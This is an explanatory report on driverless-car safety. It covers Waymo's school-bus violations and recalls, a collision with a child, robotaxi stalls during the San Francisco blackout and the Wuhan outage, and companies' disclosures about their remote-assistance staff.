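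Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff a prompt: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The car's sensors and software had handled the difficult part well, since the car had stopped and sent the right question to a person, but remote assistance then made the car less safe.

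The NTSB has not yet said why the agent gave that answer. The bus's lights may have been hard to see on the screen, or the agent may have misread the question or rushed because other requests were waiting. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. A wrong "no" is much more serious than a wrong "yes" because it sends an empty car past children who may be about to cross, rather than delaying it for a minute. The software could therefore require a second agent to agree before the car passes something that looks like a school bus. That would protect against one person's carelessness, but much less against a poor picture, which could fool both agents.

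People often break this law, as the five human drivers did. Their violations can't serve as a human benchmark, because nobody has counted the drivers who met buses that morning and stopped. They also don't excuse the agent, because a person sitting in the Waymo would have had the bus in front of them and would already have seen the car stop for it.

### Most reported incidents came after the fix

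On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a completed recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus violations NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished updating its cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency described "a large number of reported incidents" but withheld the total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

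Waymo's cars drove far more miles after the update than before it, so the fact that most of the incidents came afterwards doesn't prove that the update did nothing. The cars drove about 18 million miles with the fault before 17 November 2025, and roughly 100 million from then until the end of May 2026, when the school year was ending. Even if the update had cut violations per mile by 80%, there would still have been slightly more violations after it than before. People were also watching for violations by then, so they probably reported a larger share of them.

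The update did not fully solve the problem. The Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November 2025, though some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. That cannot explain the error of 12 January, and two days later another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. One cause of the 12 January error was false information that a person gave the car before it drove on, and no change to the handling of priority vehicles could have removed that cause.

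Several faults can produce the same violation, and fixing one exposes the next. In its query, NHTSA asks what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo's engineers can test a correction by replaying recorded encounters with the new software, but this covers only the causes they know about. A regulator would need to see how many stopped buses the updated cars have met, and how many they passed, before accepting that a fault is gone. If the cars had met 3,000 and passed none, the regulator could be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the violation rate was below one in 1,000.

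### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, during the morning school run, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB describes the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane when the girl got out of the last one. She ran across the road between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

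A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. Cruise's staff had apparently not called 911, and the Cruise car had moved before they could intervene.

Waymo said that its car had braked to less than 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This is plausible, because with hard braking from 17 mph, starting to brake about a quarter of a second later would account for the whole difference, and a person could easily be that much slower than a computer.

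However, the model assumes the human driver was going as fast as the Waymo, and a careful driver might have been going slower. If the same driver had been travelling at 12 mph when the girl appeared, they would have stopped just short of her, even with their slower reaction. NHTSA's inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), concentrates on whether the car was cautious enough, given the hour, the school nearby, and the children and crossing guard in the area.

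The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. But a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, or 1.6 seconds of travel at 17 mph. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside that zone. NHTSA, writing five days after the crash, placed the girl behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB later used video to place her between two cars in a queue. In both accounts, vehicles beside the road blocked the view and children were likely to be getting out of them, so a driver had enough reason to slow down.

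Waymo's overall crash record cannot show whether its cars drive too fast past schools, which is what NHTSA wants to know. Driving near schools makes up a tiny share of the fleet's miles, so the fleet could hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still be too fast there.

### How a fix reaches the whole fleet

When a maker recalls ordinary cars, the owners have to take them to a garage, and some never do. Waymo owns all its cars and can update them remotely. Its safety committee approved an urgent correction for the school-bus fault on 30 October 2025, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The installation finished eight weeks after the first incident Waymo later linked to the fault. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, when every affected car already had the new software.

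Updating in stages limits the damage if the correction itself is faulty, but leaves some cars running the old software for longer. Fast remote updates give driverless fleets a clear advantage over human drivers, who cannot all learn from one person's mistake in 12 days. But remote updates can also spread faults, as happened when Waymo distributed this one a few weeks earlier. A company that can change every car's behaviour within days needs to test each change more thoroughly than one whose mistakes reach only newly built cars.

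Waymo's recall of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 came even later than the school-bus recall. The vehicles' software could let them hit barriers in the road (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025; NHTSA letter, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*). The recall covered only software older than a release of 7 November 2024, six months before the filing. The date of a recall is therefore a poor guide to when a fleet was unsafe, because the danger may already have passed.

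Other faults take longer to correct. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but still drive into the water. By 20 April it had tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and changed the cars' maps, according to NHTSA, but it had no final remedy when it filed the recall in May 2026. The changes restricted the conditions in which the cars could drive until the software could handle flooded roads. Such a restriction works only if the company can predict where the water will be. A limit based on the weather forecast would not keep cars away from a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

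Waymo filed a further recall in June, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), over cars driving at speed through motorway roadworks. Flooded lanes and motorway roadworks are rare in a fleet's mileage, but most people recognise them easily. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out motorways, so it would miss a crash in motorway roadworks.

Recall counts are a poor way to rank companies. Waymo told NHTSA that all 3,067 vehicles in the school-bus recall had the defect, but this means only that they ran the same software. Most may never have passed a bus illegally. A company that watches its cars closely and reports what it finds will also have more recalls than one that does neither.

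Tesla's robotaxis are at a much earlier stage of scrutiny. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency's notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs (Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi). The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA has no reports of related crashes or injuries. On 9 October the agency opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition. Opening a review does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

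Three videos are too few to show how often the cars speed, but this allegation is easier to check than most. Every trip past a school during the hours of the lower limit can be checked, even if no child is near the road. Comparing Tesla's speed records with the times when each lower limit was in force would give a violation rate without waiting for a crash.

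## When whole fleets stop

A fire at an electricity substation helped leave nearly a third of San Francisco without power on Saturday 20 December 2025. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's cars stood in junctions with their hazard lights flashing. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Both are common-cause failures, in which one event disables many vehicles at once, but the cars seem to have stopped for different reasons. The San Francisco cars could still drive but were waiting for a human response, while the Wuhan cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's computers.

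### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits at the junction until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company adopted these checks out of caution early in its deployment. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

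Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. San Francisco gave its account two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also presents the views of the fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
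|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation, where a Waymo is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire in Chinatown, where a Waymo blocks one of the units |
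| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of obstructions reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blackout area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the state's definition of a car unable to continue without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, which officials at a city hearing in March put at 63 or more. Each car made nearly two stops on average, and a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mistakenly gives the number of stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

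Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops of at least two minutes include some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits behind another stationary vehicle, and that some of the cars it fetched had parked out of the way. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. But the stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the true total could be several times that.

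Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo's explanation fits the figures better, because if the connection had failed across the area, the assistants could not have answered, and many more cars would have needed a person to come and move them. Local gaps in coverage may still have made the delays worse.

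The stopped cars blocked public transport and took up emergency dispatchers' time, according to the city's records. San Francisco identified 42 separate incidents at known locations between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved several cars. In seven incidents, a Waymo blocked a city bus or tram, one of them for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, including one call that lasted 53 minutes, and spent a total of 2 hours 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

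Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city found records of at least four. The city thinks its counts are far too low because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also accepts that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, which Waymo considers the main cause of the gridlock.

Waymo stopped carrying passengers at 5:55, but cars already on the road still had to find somewhere to park or drive back to the depot, in some cases through dark junctions. By then the mayor had called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to remove the cars.

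At a state hearing on 9 January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later. In March it still would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so nobody outside the company can say whether a typical stop lasted three minutes or 20.

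### How the queue grew

Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long each answer took, so the figures in this example are assumed. Suppose 800 cars are driving in the blackout area and 20 remote assistants are available. (Waymo had about 70 on duty for its whole fleet in February 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).) If each answer takes 30 seconds, the 20 assistants can give 40 answers a minute.

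If each car needs help once every 80 minutes on an ordinary day, the fleet sends 10 requests a minute. Three-quarters of the assistants are free at any moment, and every car gets an answer in 30 seconds.

Now suppose the dark signals make each car need help after every 16 minutes of driving. The fleet sends 50 requests a minute, 10 more than the assistants can answer, so at first the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute. The growth slows as more cars stop, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The backlog levels off at 160 cars, when the 640 still moving send 40 requests a minute, as many as the assistants can answer. Each stop then lasts 160/40, or 4 minutes.

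When cars send requests faster than they can be answered, the length of a stop settles at the number of cars divided by the number of answers per minute, minus the minutes a car drives between requests. Here that is 800/40 − 16 = 4 minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if every car is moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 10 | 5 | 30 seconds |
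| 22 minutes | 36 | about 20 | under 40 seconds |
| 16 minutes | 50 | 160 | 4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 160 | 600 | 15 minutes |

From the second row to the third, demand rises by less than 40%, but each stop becomes more than six times as long. The delay comes with almost no warning, because cars still get answers within seconds when demand is at 90% of capacity. This may be why Waymo saw no notable problems in the first hours of the blackout, although it had detected dark traffic signals from noon.

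Once the assistants are overloaded, slower answers make stops much longer. If a confusing junction takes 45 seconds to assess instead of 30, the stop grows from 4 minutes to 14. Five more assistants would cut the stop to less than a minute.

The real overload was probably milder than the 4-minute case, shorter, or confined to fewer cars. Forty stops a minute would be 2,400 in an hour, but Waymo's cars made only 1,593 long stops in 11 hours.

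The example also assumes that a car can leave as soon as it has its answer. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If the assistants answer requests in order of arrival, they may answer a car in the middle of a jam while the car at the front is still waiting, and then neither moves. Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could compound delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

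### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and its staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It also told the city that it had improved training for the people who answer the emergency hotline and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

Marking the region is probably the most useful of these changes. In the worked example, reducing requests by a fifth would remove nearly all of the waiting without any new staff. But each confirmation was also a safety check, so fewer requests would mean fewer checks. Waymo has not said how often its assistants told a car to stay where it was, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection the checks gave.

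A blackout marker also helps only with blackouts. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require back-up remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. She and Philip Koopman think operators should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco has similarly asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that city agencies can test in exercises.

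Tesla told the state commission that its California service, which has human drivers in the cars, is more reliable than Waymo's and cited the blackout as proof, according to Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators*. A driver on board can take a car through a dark junction without waiting for an answer. That supports keeping the driver, but it doesn't show how Tesla's cars would cope without one.

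Eleven months after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo paused its service in the city on 18 November 2026 after several of its cars caused traffic jams at flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). When more storms approached, the company shut down the service in advance, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, with no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

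Pausing early is an improvement on December because it keeps the cars out of everyone's way. But passengers lose the service in bad weather, when walking and cycling are also least attractive. A city that depended on robotaxis would need another way to move those people, especially in an evacuation.

A regulator can also bar a whole fleet from some roads. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways on 17 November because of an "imminent hazard", after what the company called encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

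### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of robotaxis blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of robotaxis at 100 or more in a video cited by Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police.

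One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road. Wang recounts his trip in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody at customer service answered. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took almost two hours.

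Other passengers varied in how easily they reached help. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) cites one who reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button and then got out. The system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

Police said that nobody was hurt, but there were collisions. Wang mentions videos of robotaxis hit from behind by other vehicles, and 数智研究社 (2026), in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, reports several such crashes, in which drivers could not avoid a stopped car in time. Neither source gives a count. A few collisions would be unsurprising, because even if each stopped car had a 3% chance of a collision, 100 cars would have three on average.

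#### The cause is still unpublished

The police blamed a "system failure", a term that covers many kinds of fault. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. Lu's experience supports this, since his car could still drive to the side once the emergency system had responded. 数智研究社 reported in July that the cars had lost their link to the cloud and stopped under their rule for reaching a minimal risk condition, but it named no official source.

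On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the findings of an investigation. Five months later, Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had fixed. Other operators therefore cannot check whether their own fleets share the weakness, or whether an attacker could trigger it.

China's draft mandatory safety standard, in a version completed in June, requires an automated driving system to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would rule out a car stopping in a live lane just because it had lost its connection, if it could still reach the roadside. The rule might also have helped in San Francisco, where the connection mostly worked but no remote assistant was free.

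#### The pause on permits

Chinese regulators suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles nationwide in response to the Wuhan outage. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, reports that companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities. Three government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and asked them to review their own operations. Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running.

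The review ended in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first new permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Baidu's cars returned to Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, 凤凰网科技 reported, passengers could book them in three districts but not in the busy centre.

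Wuhan's passengers lost the service for four months after the cars blocked the roads for an evening. Waymo resumed service the day after the San Francisco blackout, except in areas still without power. If reliability means whether a passenger can get a ride, it should be measured by counting the regulator's response as well as the breakdown. The Chinese pause also held back companies whose cars had not failed. That was reasonable while nobody knew whether their cars had the same fault, but it would be easier to defend if the authorities had published the cause.

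### Everyday obstructions

Robotaxis were blocking streets long before the blackout. City officials had documented dozens of cases by August 2023, when California approved Waymo's commercial service, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. According to Tandon and colleagues, about 10 robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, and several in Austin pulled over during severe weather in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

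Emergency crews lose time even when they can get a stopped driverless car to move. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told the March hearing that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Waymo's representatives agreed that emergency crews should not have to do this job.

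#### Why the counts are so poor

Crash statistics omit almost all of these stoppages, because a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything isn't counted as a crash. If another driver runs into the stopped car, the collision is counted, but the report may not include how long the car had been there. There is also no human benchmark, since nobody counts how often human drivers block fire engines.

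California's reporting had the same gap until recently. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that robotaxi companies had to report collisions but gave no detailed information on stoppages. The commission now defines a stoppage event as a stop in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help, excluding routine waits such as those at red lights. Companies must report totals and averages for stops of 30 seconds or more. For each stop of two minutes or more, they must also report the location, the duration and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a bus or tram, a fire station or an emergency vehicle.

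Waymo, Cruise and Zoox had asked the commission to collect reports only of stops in which someone had to retrieve the car. Under that rule, the blackout would have produced about 63 reports instead of 1,593, and a car that held up traffic for 20 minutes before driving on would not have been included.

These reports would be enough to calculate a rate per mile, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly data and San Francisco cannot see the details. A very rough estimate can be made from 13 December, a fairly typical Saturday, when the city found six reported incidents and Waymo had about 1,000 cars there. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives a fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving over four million miles a week in February, or about 190 miles per vehicle per day. On those figures, somebody reported an obstruction about once every 32,000 miles. For comparison, Waymo's cars in San Francisco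 have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles.

One Saturday is a tiny sample, the cars may have driven less in December than in February, and some of the six incidents may have involved other companies. Public reports also cover few stops. On the day of the blackout, there was one located report for every 38 stops Waymo recorded, though many of those stops may not have bothered anyone.

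### Delay weighed against crashes avoided

Waymo's comparison implies that its cars had about 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about one fewer every 5 million miles. A thousand cars each driving 190 miles a day cover 5 million miles in about 26 days. Obstruction would have to cause a death or serious injury about once every four weeks to cancel the benefit in San Francisco.

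On present evidence, the crashes avoided by Waymo's cars very probably outweigh the harm from delaying emergency crews, because most days are nothing like 20 December. City records list three cases that day in which the cars hindered the fire department. At that daily rate, there would be about 80 cases in 26 days, and one in 80 would have to end in a death or serious injury for the harm from delay to equal the harm avoided in crashes. That is conceivable, because a 40-minute wait for an ambulance can easily kill someone whose heart has stopped. The city's filing does not include the outcome for the patient in this case.

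This does not excuse the delays, because most of the remedies would not cause more crashes. A company can employ more assistants, answer its emergency hotline promptly and take its cars off the road before a storm without changing how they drive. Safety and avoiding delays conflict only where a car must choose between waiting for confirmation and going ahead without it, as at a junction where the traffic lights are out.

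The calculation is also based on ordinary years, and the worst case is an earthquake. Encounters between emergency crews and stopped cars should rise in proportion to both the number of stopped cars and the number of emergency calls. If an earthquake doubled both compared with the blackout, crews would meet about four times as many stopped cars, or 12 instead of three. Mobile networks might also fail. In December, more than 1,500 stops ended with the car driving on by itself, often after an assistant had answered. Without a connection, many of those cars would have stayed where they were until recovery crews got through the same blocked streets to move them.

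## What companies disclose about their remote staff

How well a fleet copes with a blackout or an earthquake depends on how often its vehicles need help and how many people are available to give it. Companies publish very little about either. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, made the only systematic attempt to find out when he sent 14 questions to seven US companies on 3 February 2026. Among other things, he asked how often their vehicles needed help, where the remote staff worked, what licences they held, how long requests took, and whether remote staff had contributed to any crash or near miss.

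Waymo and Aurora (2026) answered on 17 February, four other companies on 3 March and Tesla on 26 March. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent follow-up questions and published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The table combines those findings with the companies' letters. Delay means the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote agent.

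| Company | Where remote staff work | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 (worst case 500) | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | No, but see below |
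| Zoox | United States | Only a worst case, 333 | No |

### How often vehicles ask for help

None of the seven companies answered this question. Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla cited trade secrets for the questions it skipped. Nuro wrote that publishing details could create security weaknesses. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and Zoox did not address the question.

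Waymo and May Mobility also argued that the figure would mislead people. Waymo's cars send requests even when they could proceed without help, and they resolve the "vast majority" themselves before an agent answers. A company could cut its count by making its cars less cautious. This is a good reason not to rank companies by raw requests, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. Companies would avoid most of the problem by reporting how often, per 1,000 miles, a person's answer changed what the vehicle did or ended a stop.

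Motional came closest to giving a number. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company presents this as progress, and it probably is, but the percentages don't show how much the total number of interactions changed. Suppose Motional had 1,000 interactions in 2022, 900 of them about obstacles. If obstacle interactions fell to six and the other 100 stayed the same, the total fell by almost 90%. If obstacle interactions fell to 60 and other kinds rose to 940, the total did not change.

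Staffing figures do not show how often the cars need help either. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is 11,760 agent-hours a week, during which the cars drive about four million miles, or 340 miles per agent-hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, agents who never pause can handle one every 3 miles, while agents who are busy for one minute in 20 handle one every 57 miles. Waymo's cars drive about 10 miles for each paid trip, including empty miles. The same staffing could therefore serve cars that need help anywhere from three times a trip to once in six trips.

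If agents gave a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 requests, the first of those two fleets would receive about 14 such answers a week and the second fewer than one.

Waymo contends that the number of requests is not material to understanding how its driving system performs. This is largely right for its past crash record, because the crash counts already include the effects of good and bad advice. But an average crash record is a poor guide to what happens when help is slow, as it was in the San Francisco blackout. Waymo's growth also depends on the number of requests, which affects how many agents it needs. At February's ratio of agents to cars, the 20,000 cars Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen and expects them to keep falling, so it may need far fewer agents, but outsiders cannot check this.

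### What the delay figures measure

Markey asked how long it takes a person to start dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the instruction. Most of the figures he received cover only the signal's travel time, leaving out the time a request spends in a queue and the time an agent spends looking at the scene. Only Waymo gave any indication of the whole interval, which it described as "a matter of seconds" on average. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request, so it must have such figures, but its letter does not include them.

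Markey's office treated the spread in delays, from 100 to 300 milliseconds, as evidence of serious risk, but the figures do not support that conclusion. The office cited a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues to suggest that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. However, six of the seven companies say their staff do not steer, and the office acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

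For a car waiting at a blocked lane, using an agent in the Philippines instead of Arizona adds about a fifth of a second, which is less than 1% of the total if the exchange takes 30 seconds. A delayed picture could still mislead an agent, since a person walking at normal speed moves about 70 centimetres in half a second, May Mobility's worst-case delay. The vehicle should catch that error with its own sensors before it moves.

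Delay matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure for it. Its remote staff can take direct control only when the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and only if the driving system grants access. They can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a badly placed car without waiting for a crew. The 10 mph limit is slightly below the speed of about 12 mph that the 5G researchers considered safe for their vehicle, but a car at 10 mph still travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, and there may be pedestrians around it. Tesla says it checks connection quality before accepting commands, but it did not say what delay it tolerates or how often its staff drive.

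Waymo has a more limited tool, which it says it has never used outside training. If a car stops in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane.

A few seconds can matter after a collision even when nobody drives remotely. Waymo wrote in a letter that alerts asking staff to confirm a collision should reach them in about 100 milliseconds, but that a car that detects a collision is designed to pull over whether or not they answer. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman in 2023 because it pulled over before anyone had looked. Waymo's letter mentions no exception for collisions with pedestrians, but there may be one, because its car that hit a child in Santa Monica moved to the kerb only later, when an agent directed it there.

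### Whether a vehicle can refuse bad advice

All seven companies said their vehicles keep driving themselves during remote assistance and will not follow unsafe advice. Waymo pointed to a video in which one of its cars waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The company tests this ability with every software release but has not published the results.

The car in the video could detect the cyclist, but a vehicle has much less basis for rejecting an agent's answer to a question it could not resolve itself. In Austin, the Waymo accepted an agent's wrong answer about the school bus, and Markey's office took the error as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances. Those assurances may well be true of collisions, which the sensors can detect, yet offer little protection when an agent misreads a sign, a signal or a gesture. May Mobility wrote that its agents can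 approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".

The office also asked whether a slow connection had given the Austin agent outdated information. The bus had its stop arms out the whole time the Waymo waited, so an image a fraction of a second old would still have shown them out.

The companies gave similar assurances about lost connections. Aurora's trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, and Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over. Markey's office saw these assurances as an admission that the vehicles rely on remote staff. The vehicles do need remote staff to complete some trips, but a vehicle that can park itself without a connection does not need one to avoid a crash. None of the companies said in their letters how often a vehicle fails to reach the roadside, or what happens when a hundred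 vehicles lose contact together, as they probably did in Wuhan.

### Location, licences and shifts

According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey learned of Waymo's overseas staff the day after he sent his letters, when the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some worked in the Philippines. About half of Waymo's agents work there. Republican Representative Buddy Carter has also raised concerns about them, The Star reported.

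The agents in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, not US ones. Waymo says they learn the local road rules for the places they serve, pass a test for each type of request, and requalify every six months. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and deals with the police. The other six companies require US licences, though Motional makes exceptions for a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one.

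Markey's office reasonably argues that a US licence is a basic check that someone knows the rules of the road, but the licence test does not cover judging a junction from camera images, and a task-specific exam may be more relevant. The agent who made the mistake in Austin worked in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States would not have prevented it. Waymo measures its agents' accuracy and handling time. If it published error rates for each centre, adjusted for the kinds of request each one handles, people could see whether location matters.

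Working hours also differ between companies. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla's staff typically spend seven and a half hours at their desks. None of the companies published its error rate by hour of shift, so outsiders cannot tell whether longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

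### What answers to a senator can show

The letters are useful evidence of what companies are willing to say publicly. They established that one company lets its remote staff drive and that another employs half its agents abroad. A company takes a risk if it gets such specific statements wrong, because a former employee or an investigator could contradict them.

Statements about performance deserve less trust, because the companies chose what to answer and Markey's office did not test the systems. Motional wrote that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss. Five weeks after the error in Austin, Waymo declined to answer the same question, calling the details confidential. That error may not have met Markey's definition of a relevant event, but readers cannot tell from the refusal how many such events, if any, Waymo had to report.

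Waymo commissioned an outside check from the certification company TÜV SÜD, which visited one of its centres for several days in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed an industry code of practice. Such an audit can show that agents receive the promised training and do not drive the cars, but it is a poor test of how often they give the wrong answer.

### Rules since the survey

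When the findings came out, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and promised a bill on delay, qualifications, location and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The AV Safety Data Act, which he had introduced in January, would require companies to report mileage and unplanned stoppages.

California has gone further with revised regulations of April 2026, which require companies to report immobilised vehicles and certain system failures, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). On 30 September the governor also signed SB 1246, which covers remote staff and emergency response and takes effect in July 2028.

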